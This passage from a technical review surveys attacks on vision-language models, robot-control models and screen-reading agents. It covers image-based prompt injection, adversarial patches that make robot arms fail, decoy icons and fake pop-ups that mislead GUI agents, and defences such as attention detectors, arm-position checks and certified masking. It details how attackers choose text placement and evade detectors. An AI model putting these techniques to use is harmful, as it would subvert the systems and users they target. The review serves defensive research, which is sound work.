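Ling and colleagues put the same physical object in three places and had a success rate of 70% where attention was lowest, 82% where it was intermediate and 87% where it was highest. They do not report the number of trials. With 100 trials per place, the 17-point gap between the lowest and highest rates would be about three standard errors, but the 5-point gap between the top two could easily be chance. Moving an object through a room also changes its distance from the camera, its angle and its background, and any of these could produce the same ranking. In a simulated scene, they found that a map of success rates was similar to the attention map, but they do not give a correlation coefficient.

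Other features of the scene had far larger effects. The table averages their results over six models, except for the first row, where they do not name the models.

| What changed | Range tested | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at the chosen place | Lowest to highest of three places | 70% to 87% |
| Size of the object in the simulated city | 3% to 13% of the image | 2% to 90% |
| Distance from the vehicle | 5 metres to 1 metre | 23% to 93% |
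| Viewing angle from the vehicle | 60 degrees to straight on | 15% to 92% |

The ranges are arbitrary, so the rows do not exactly measure each factor's relative importance. But an attacker could lose nearly all of the effect by choosing a highly attended place that was too far away or at a bad angle.

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead started by looking for places where text would be legible. They used a segmentation model to divide photographs into regions and preferred large, evenly textured ones, such as pavement or water. They also favoured the top right and bottom middle of the image because text there had worked better in their trials, but they give no success rates by position. Rotary position bias might help to explain the bottom middle, but not the top right.

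Nagaraja and colleagues targeted GPT-4-turbo. With conspicuous text in the middle of the picture, twelve different wordings succeeded in 73% to 100% of cases. When they shrank the text, the average success rate for the eight best wordings fell to 38% at the largest of the reduced sizes and 0% at the smallest. They also tried to hide the text by making it nearly the same colour as its background. The best wording succeeded in 64% of cases at the highest contrast they report for it and 18% when the text matched the region's average colour. Size and contrast had large effects even with the method of placement fixed, but the researchers did not test the effect of location with size and contrast fixed.

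In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) also chose where to put text by legibility, looking for the areas of most even colour. LLaVA-Next-72B had to identify the breed in 500 photographs of cats and dogs, and got 91% right without an attack. Zhu added text suggesting a particular wrong breed, limiting every colour change to 16/255. One copy of the text succeeded in 48.6% of cases, and four copies in different places succeeded in 65.4%. Eight copies did no better than four. These are the best results over several text sizes, but the gain from using four copies instead of one is more than five standard errors. Like Kwak and colleagues' results, this suggests that using several places can matter more than finding the best one.

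### Why legibility can matter more than earlier attention

A square object that covers 3% of a 336 by 336 pixel image is about 58 pixels wide, so a line of ten letters across it has fewer than 6 pixels for each letter. If the object covers 13% of the image, each letter gets about 12 pixels. When the strokes of a letter blur together, the image tokens no longer contain the information needed to read it, however much attention they receive.

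Text that people find readable does not always work well on the models. Ten volunteers rated text tilted by 45 degrees the most readable, but in the simulated city the tilt cut the average success rate across Ling and colleagues' six models from 90% to 47%.

For the attack to work, the model must also follow the text it reads. In a preliminary test by Zhu, every model could report the words in a picture, but only the larger ones followed a simple instruction written there. Extra attention might help a model read faint words, but it does not make the model treat them as an instruction.

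Like an adversarial patch, the text also replaces part of the image, so the attention map from the original image may be a poor guide. The two placement rules may also agree more often than they seem to, because attention sinks in image encoders often lie in plain background, and the peaks of a CLIP map can therefore fall on the even surfaces that make text easy to read. Ling and colleagues' test cannot separate these explanations. That would require comparing equally legible surfaces that receive different amounts of attention.

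### Text that draws attention to itself

*Cure or Poison?* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2025) provides some evidence that text attracts attention to a part of an image that would otherwise be blank. Wang, Wang and Cai added a white strip below each photograph and either left it blank or wrote a question about the photograph in it. In layers 4 and 12 of the CLIP encoder used by LLaVA-1.5, attention looked similar whether or not the strip contained text. In layer 24, the last, attention concentrated on the text.

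This comparison rests on one example image. Wang and colleagues also examined 35 images and found that the 32 tokens covering the text attended strongly to themselves. Attention capture requires tokens elsewhere in the image to attend to the text, which they did not measure across the 35 images. The pattern does fit the earlier finding that a few heads in the second half of CLIP carry information about written text.

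The test used 1,000 questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. The effect on answers was large in some models and reversed in another.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, question given as text | 84.0% | 74.4% | 80.2% |
| Blank strip, question given as text | 84.0% | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Question in the strip and as text | 64.0% | 63.2% | 83.0% |
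| Question in the strip, with a general request to answer it | 55.0% | 54.0% | 82.1% |

The blank strip made almost no difference, so the writing caused the change. In the third row, LLaVA-1.5 lost 20 points even though it still received the question as text, so difficulty reading the question from the image cannot fully explain the loss. With the question only in the strip, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP answered "yes" 99% of the time.

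Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to CLIP's attention to text, but they did not reduce that attention to see whether the answers recovered. Qwen2.5-VL became slightly more accurate with the question in the image. On one example pair, adding text changed the deep layers of its image encoder much less than CLIP's. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's encoder copes better because its training included documents and other images that contain text. Whether text in an image captures attention may therefore depend on the encoder.

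### A map made for one task may not suit another

Vision-language models also attend to different regions depending on what the user asks. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B on 4,887 everyday scenes. The models had to point either to where they would look for a named object or to what they would look at to remember the scene. Zhang compared the results with the eye movements of people who had done similar tasks with the same images.

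The table shows average correlations between the models' maps and human maps for scenes that contained the object. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. The first two rows use the locations that the models named, and the last two use attention weights from inside the language model.

| Map | Search map against human search | Search map against human memory viewing | Memory map against human memory viewing | Memory map against human search |
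|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, named locations | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Gemma, named locations | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Qwen, attention weights | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Gemma, attention weights | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Each map fit people doing the same task better than people doing the other task. The difference remained when the object was absent, though it was smaller in the attention weights. With the object absent, Qwen's search map had a correlation of 0.21 with human search and 0.15 with memory viewing.

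Part of the difference between the two attention maps could come from the choice of layers. Zhang used different layers for the two tasks and chose them by how well they matched human gaze on 54 other images. The locations that the models named do not depend on this choice, but they are answers and do not measure attention directly.

This matters for SAGA because Kwak and colleagues took the attention map from a model captioning the photograph, then asked the target models to describe the same photograph. If a user instead asked whether there was a stop sign in the background, the target might attend to regions that the captioning map ranked low. No experiment here compares attacks whose map was made with the target's question to attacks whose map was made with a different one. In models whose image encoder does not receive the question, the encoder's attention would stay the same whatever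 the user asked, so a CLIP map like Ling and colleagues' cannot adapt to the user's task.

### Robot-control models

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Most of the tests below use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. These tests show that an adversarial patch can work in many places, but moving it without changing its pixels can make it stop working.

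*TAPDreamer* (2026) provides the clearest test of location. It attacks FastWAM, a robot control model that also learns to predict how a scene will develop. When the researchers optimised a patch separately for each of four positions, the robot completed none of its tasks. When they copied the patch from the upper left corner to the other three, the robot completed 93.5% to 95.0% of its tasks, about as many as with a patch of random pixels. Each result covers 40 tasks with 50 trials each, so chance cannot explain the difference. Gu and colleagues found much the same in image classifiers.

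An attacker can avoid this problem by training one patch for many locations. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a patch trained at random positions, rotations and angles so that it does not depend on a particular place in the image.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect of location in more realistic scenes. The patch is a simulated 25-centimetre square on the table. Both of the robot's cameras see it in perspective, and objects can partly hide it. It disrupted the robot more when it lay under an object the robot had to handle than when it lay somewhere unrelated to the task. An attacker could choose which object to disrupt by moving the same patch under it.

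On FastWAM, this attack cut average task success from 95.5% to between 32.5% and 35.3%, depending on the loss function, while a random patch cut it to 62.3%. The patch also worked on LaWAM, a model not used to train the patch. Average success there fell from 99% to between 36.8% and 41.8%, compared with 92.3% for a random patch.

Liu and colleagues chose the patch's location based on the task, not on attention. They also trained the patch only under task objects, so some of its advantage there may come from testing it where it was trained. The wrist camera also gets a close view of anything beneath the object the robot is reaching for. A fairer test of location would optimise a separate patch for each place, as *TAPDreamer* does.

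Only one of these attacks uses attention to choose the location. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, assume that the attacker sees only the beginning of a task. For each part of the image, they sum the attention from each instruction word over all heads and take the highest value for any word. They then put the patch where the total is greatest. With 40 frames to learn from, the attack made OpenVLA fail in 81% of attempts on average, compared with 55% to 56% for three earlier attacks. The new attack also uses a different loss, which shifts the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and makes the arm's path less smooth. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the placement contributed.

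A patch in the corner of an image can also draw a robot model's attention. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) trained patches to distort the image tokens and their match with the instruction, without rewarding attention. They placed a patch in the top left corner of OpenVLA's camera image, away from the task area. In the first layer of the language model, the attention of three sampled words moved from the robot arm and relevant objects to the patch. The shift was still visible in the last layer. A patch of random noise barely changed the attention pattern.

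These attention maps are averages over heads for a few words, and Xu and colleagues did not restore the original attention to see whether the robot recovered. Their attack raised OpenVLA's average failure rate from 25% to 100%, while random noise raised it to 47%. OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which also use a wrist camera, failed less often (65% and 46% of the time), even though the attack put a separate patch in each camera's view.

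### Agents that read screens

An agent that operates a computer from screenshots has to find the right button among many, so a misleading element can draw its clicks wherever it appears. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) shows cases where plausible decoy icons drew agents' clicks away from the correct target. One of the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer commercial model than any in SAGA's tests. These cases do not compare the same icon in places that receive more and less attention.

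A pilot study in *EVA* (2025) varied the appearance and message of fake pop-up windows. Whether the agent clicked depended on the message, not on the window's position, size or colours. Unlike a distant paper bag, a pop-up on a screenshot is usually large and sharp enough to read wherever it appears, so a better position helps less.

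## What tests of defences show about attention and attack success

If an attack has to draw attention to work, a defender should be able to stop it by watching for unusual attention or by limiting how much attention one region can get. Researchers have tried both, so their results are evidence about whether attacks need to draw attention. Unusual attention is often a useful warning sign, but some attacks do severe damage while an attention-based detector does no better than guessing. The defences with the strongest guarantees do not use attention.

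### Comparing an image with its reconstruction

A detector can't flag every token that gets a lot of attention, because plain background often gets a lot in unaltered images. *ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for changes in attention after squares of the image are redrawn. It hides half of the squares at random, and a masked autoencoder, a network trained on clean images to fill in gaps, redraws them. For patch attacks, it does this twice so that every square is redrawn. The autoencoder can't predict an adversarial pattern from its surroundings, so it tends to replace the pattern with something ordinary.

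They then run both versions of the image through the classifier and compare the attention. To combine the layers, they use a method called attention rollout:

$$\tilde A_l=\tfrac12\,(A_l+I)\,\tilde A_{l-1}.$$

Here $A_l$ is the table of attention weights in layer *l*, and the identity matrix *I* represents the part of each token that carries over unchanged. The class token's row in $\tilde A_l$ estimates how much each square has contributed to that token up to layer *l*. The detector's score is the distance between this row for the original image and the same row for the reconstruction. A second detector compares the class tokens of the two images directly.

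A detector raises an alarm when an image's score exceeds a threshold. The false-positive rate is the percentage of clean images that cause an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

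A detector with a high AUC can still miss many attacks. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 catches only half of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, and one with an AUC of 0.99 catches 83%. Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high when attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, the detector raises about ten false alarms for every real attack.

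The table gives AUCs on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. CaiT is a vision transformer that adds the class token only in its last layers.

| Attack | ViT-B, attention | ViT-B, class token | DeiT, attention | DeiT, class token | CaiT, attention | CaiT, class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, bounded perturbation | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.790 | 1.000 |
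| CW, small total change | 0.942 | 0.989 | 0.872 | 0.999 | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| SGM, made on another model | 0.909 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.990 | 0.709 | 0.981 |
| Patch-Fool | 0.994 | 0.780 | 0.896 | 0.998 | 0.687 | 0.901 |

On ViT-B, attention was a much better signal for Patch-Fool than the class token. It also beat comparing the same two images by their pixels (AUC 0.668) or by the classifier's predicted probabilities (0.828). But on DeiT and CaiT, the class token was the better signal for every attack. Sun and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the models are built.

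The version of Patch-Fool used in the test rewards attention to the patch, so the change in the attention map is expected and does not show that a patch must change the map to succeed. The score measures how much attention changed, not whether it moved towards the patch. Because the map is averaged over heads, it could also miss a patch that draws attention in only a few of them.

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *PROTEGO*, also started from the observation that attacks change attention maps, but their detector is a single linear layer that uses the features of the class token, not attention weights, to tell clean images from adversarial ones. They report AUCs above 0.95 for all six attacks they tried, but their table supports this for only 16 of the 18 combinations of attack and model. The two exceptions were on a ViT-B that divides images into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, where the AUC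 was 0.925 for one bounded attack and 0.931 for Patch-Fool.

Any successful attack on these classifiers must change the class token by the last layer, whether or not it captures attention. The high AUCs of detectors that use the class token are therefore weak evidence about whether attacks need to capture attention. Protego also learns from adversarial examples, so it may do worse on attacks unlike those in its training data.

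### Suppressing suspicious tokens

A defence can also try to remove the patch's influence and recover the right answer. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, do this before the first attention step, so they can't use attention to find the patch. They use softmax to turn the numbers in each image token into a probability distribution *p*, and compare it with *q*, the average distribution at the same place in clean images. Their score is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

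$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12H(p)-\tfrac12H(q),$$

where *H* is entropy. The divergence is zero if *p* and *q* are identical and largest if they do not overlap. The defence picks the two to eight tokens with the highest scores and distorts them with a random combination of three transformations, for example by shrinking extreme values.

ViT-B classified 80.5% of clean ImageNet images correctly. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels cut this to 3.6%, and the defence brought it back to 78.8%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say that, with the defence, accuracy under attack stays within 2 to 3 points of the clean figure. This is true for two of their three single-patch attacks on this model, but the third lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 4.4 points, and five patches at once lowered it by 7.1.

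The exact figures should be treated with caution because the results for two, three and four patches are identical to those for single patches of a different attack, and one reported accuracy exceeds 100%. The paper also aims to distort at least half of the patch, but its minimum of two tokens is too few. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels has the area of 6.25 token squares, so covering half of it takes at least four.

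If the results hold up, a defender can find many patches by their content alone. The results do not show how the patches worked, because distorting a token this early changes both its key and its value.

ARMOR, an older defence, masks tokens that get unusually high attention in the middle layers. In a comparison by Sun and colleagues on two collections of small images, only 3.9% to 9.8% of Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool attacks, which are optimised to draw attention, succeeded against it. ARMOR did much worse against attacks that targeted robots and had other aims.

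### A robot that checks where its arm is

Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use a source of information that a patch can't alter. A robot's joint sensors measure the position of its arm without the camera, so the defence can calculate where the arm should appear in the picture. It then compares each image token with typical tokens for the robot and for the background, which gives every square *k* a share $\pi_k$ of the total likeness to a robot. The mismatch is

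$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\,d_k^2},$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from square *k* to the nearest square in which the arm should appear. If half of the likeness lies on the arm and half on a patch 100 pixels away, *D* is about 71 pixels.

The table averages results over four sets of simulated tasks. Without an attack or a defence, OpenVLA completed 68% of its tasks and π0 completed 92%. UPA-RFAS is the attack from *When Robots Obey the Patch*, EDPA is Xu and colleagues' attack, and the phantom robot is a natural-looking picture of a second arm.

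| Model and attack | Task success, no defence | AUC of ARMOR | AUC of the arm check | Task success, arm check and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, VLA-Hijack | 2% | 0.954 | 0.992 | 62% |
| OpenVLA, UPA-RFAS | 0% | 0.853 | 0.999 | 63% |
| OpenVLA, EDPA | 0% | 0.851 | 0.995 | 62% |
| OpenVLA, phantom robot | 4% | 0.509 | 0.974 | 60% |
| π0, VLA-Hijack | 21% | 0.921 | 0.998 | 89% |
| π0, UPA-RFAS | 76% | 0.439 | 0.986 | 92% |
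| π0, EDPA | 82% | 0.513 | 0.998 | 92% |
| π0, phantom robot | 45% | 0.477 | 0.950 | 83% |

The phantom robot made OpenVLA fail nearly all of its tasks, yet ARMOR did no better than guessing at detecting it. An image region can therefore do severe damage without the kind of attention peak that ARMOR looks for. The region may still have received unusual attention, because ARMOR checks for only one pattern. The low AUCs for UPA-RFAS and EDPA on π0 are weaker evidence, since those attacks did relatively little harm there.

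Wang and colleagues also looked at how attacks change tokens inside the image encoder. A patch optimised to make OpenVLA's movements as wrong as possible mostly changed the tokens at its own location and made them resemble a robot. Other tokens changed little, which would be unexpected if the patch had captured attention throughout the encoder. VLA-Hijack, by contrast, changed tokens across the whole image. These observations come from illustrations of representative attacks, not from a count over many images.

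After detecting an attack, the defence has to find the patch. It uses gradients to calculate how strongly each pixel affects the mismatch *D*. Both the patch and the robot's real arm get high values, so influence alone does not identify the patch. The defence uses the joint sensors again to exclude the arm, then masks the keys of the most influential remaining tokens by setting their attention logits to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights exactly zero. It masks more tokens until the mismatch is small enough or the defence reaches a limit.

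In a test on a real robot arm, OpenVLA completed its task in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, 5 of 20 with a patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and a masking defence. The recovery does not show that the patch had captured attention, because masking a token removes what it passes to other tokens whether its attention weight was 90% or 1%.

### Training a model to spread its attention

A developer can train the model so that its attention is harder to concentrate, instead of looking for a patch. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PatchGuard* on models that find defects in products and abnormal regions in medical scans. The method is unrelated to a 2021 certified defence of the same name.

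They first measured the attention degree, the average number of tokens that each token attends to. They sorted brain scans into five groups by attention degree in the last layer and attacked them with a bounded perturbation. The more widely the model spread its attention, the less the attack reduced its ability to locate abnormal regions. But the scans on which the model spreads its attention widely may also differ in other ways, such as the size of the abnormal region.

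Their training experiment is better evidence. They added a term to the training loss,

$$R=\frac{1}{\sum a\,\mathbf 1(a\le\delta)},$$

where the sum covers all attention weights *a* in the last layer that are no larger than $\delta$, and $\delta$ is one divided by the number of image tokens. To reduce *R*, the model has to raise its small attention weights, which lowers the large ones. The table averages the AUC for locating abnormal pixels over four collections of images. The attack could change each colour value by at most 8/255.

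| Strength of the added term | AUC, clean images | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

All four versions had adversarial training, so the gain from 0.70 to 0.82 comes from the added term. Spreading attention too strongly undid most of the gain and made the model worse on clean images.

Nafez and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which is less convincing. They ask how much an attacker must change the tokens to cause a given change in the output of an attention layer, and derive

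$$\lVert\text{change in the tokens}\rVert\le\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert U\rVert .$$

Here *U* depends on the output change the attacker wants, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the pseudo-inverse of the table of attention weights. They argue that $\lambda_{\max}$ is larger when attention is less concentrated, so the attacker needs a bigger change to the input. But the formula gives an upper limit on that change, and a proof of robustness needs a lower limit. The formula also doesn't distinguish between the two extremes, because $\lambda_{\max}$ is 1 both when every token attends only to itself and when every token attends equally to all tokens.

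A simpler explanation is that a change to one token's value has much less effect when attention is spread out, as in the earlier example with 197 tokens. Jayasundara and colleagues disabled object detectors by spreading their attention evenly. This probably harmed the detectors because they had learned to rely on focused attention, while PatchGuard's models learned their task with attention already spread. None of the reported tests of PatchGuard used an adversarial patch, so they do not show whether spread attention prevents capture.

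### Attackers who know about the defence

A detector may work well only because the attacker had no reason to avoid it. Researchers therefore also test defences against informed attackers, who know how the defence works and optimise against it.

| Defence | What it relies on | Test against an informed attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViTGuard | Changes in attention and the class token | Small changes spread over the image, no patches | 12% to 24% of attacks succeeded undetected, compared with 42% to 56% without the defence |
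| Protego | Features of the class token | None reported | – |
| STRAP-ViT | Statistics of each token | Adversarial patches | Accuracy up to about 15 points below clean |
| Arm check | Joint sensors and image features | Two versions of one patch attack on OpenVLA | Patches that avoided detection did about as little harm as random noise |
| PatchGuard | Training that spreads attention | Several bounded attacks with full access to the model | AUC for locating abnormal pixels between 0.70 and 0.95, depending on the images and the attack |

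The ViTGuard figures are for a false-positive rate of 1%. At 5%, only about 6% to 7% of attacks got through. Avoiding detection also weakened the attack, since the ordinary version fooled the undefended classifier almost every time. But Sun and colleagues did not test an informed attacker with a patch, even though their attention detector had its clearest advantage against patches.

STRAP-ViT's loss of up to 15 points is much larger than the 2 to 3 points reported in the paper's summary. The arm check held up better, but only in one set of tasks, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it would miss an attack that changes how the model represents an object but not the robot. PatchGuard has no separate detector to avoid, so an attacker with full access to the model already takes the defence into account.

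Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo (2026) found in *Adversarial Decoys* that high attention and harmful influence can be separated, which weakens defences that rely on attention alone.

### Guarantees that hold wherever the patch lies

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a particular image, no adversarial patch up to a given size can change the model's answer. The proof covers every location and every choice of pixels, so an attacker gains nothing by knowing about the defence.

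Many of these defences cover parts of the image with blank masks. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) work out in *CertMask* how many masks are necessary. A mask of width *M* completely covers a patch of width *p* if the patch's centre falls within the mask's central stretch of length *M* − *p*. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, masks 64 pixels wide and 32 pixels apart cover a 32-pixel patch wherever it lies. That takes six positions in each direction, or 36 masks.

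PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, applies these masks in two rounds. Suppose a model recognises a dog in a clean photograph under every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch.

1. At least one mask covers the whole patch. With that mask in place, the attacked photograph is identical to the clean one under the same mask, so the model answers "dog", and it keeps doing so whichever second mask the defence adds.
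2. Some other mask may leave the patch visible, and the model may answer "cat". When the defence adds a second mask that covers the patch, the answer returns to "dog".
3. The defence accepts an answer only if it stays the same under every second mask. "Dog" passes this test and "cat" does not.

PatchCleanser's proof relies only on the fact that covered pixels can't affect the model, so it holds even if the patch would otherwise take 100% of the attention in every head, and for models that have no attention. Lyu and colleagues report that, for patches covering 2% of an ImageNet image, PatchCleanser guarantees the right answer for 62.1% of images with a vision transformer, 53.0% with a convolutional network and 53.8% with a network that uses neither attention nor convolution. With the vision transformer, the defence lowers accuracy on clean images from 84.8% to 83.9%.

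For the 62.1% of images with a guarantee, an attention map cannot help an attacker place a patch of this size, because no location works. For the other images, the proof does not establish whether a patch would work everywhere, in a few places or nowhere. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare this 62.1% with STRAP-ViT's 78.8%, but the 78.8% is accuracy under one particular attack, while the 62.1% is PatchCleanser's minimum accuracy under any patch of that size.

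CertMask needs only one round of masks, and Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% in the same setting. However, its rule can accept a label because its count exactly equals the number of masks that cover the patch. As they describe it, the rule does not prevent a wrong label from reaching the same count, so the 75.5% may not be a true guarantee.

PatchCleanser's proof starts from a clean image, but a user usually doesn't know whether an image is clean. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, October 2026), the newest of these defences, proves that if a patch fools the underlying model, the attacked image can't pass the older masking test. The older defence may still recover the right answer, but it can't certify that answer. MRCert uses combinations of up to four masks to certify some attacked images too.

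The table gives results on clean ImageNet images. PatchCURE is a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. VOT-CrossCert uses smoothing, which classifies many partial views of an image and combines the answers.

| Patch width | Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Right answer guaranteed | Attacked copies also certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
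| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 16 pixels | VOT-CrossCert | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| 32 pixels | VOT-CrossCert | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |

In exchange for its extra certificates, MRCert guarantees the right answer for fewer images than PatchCURE does. The gap is 6 points with the smaller patch and 14 with the larger one. Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images. Among those where the patch fooled the undefended model, MRCert gave a certified right answer for 35.1% with the smaller patch and 24.8% with the larger one. Checking the whole ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

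These guarantees apply only to patches within the assumed number and size. Neither PatchCURE nor VOT-CrossCert could certify any image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger. The guarantees also do not cover bounded perturbations spread over the whole image, such as SAGA's, because no small mask can hide them. For robots, Wang and colleagues describe CertVLA, a certified defence that masks the camera image repeatedly and checks whether the planned movements agree. It runs the model several times for each decision, which is a drawback for a machine that must react quickly.
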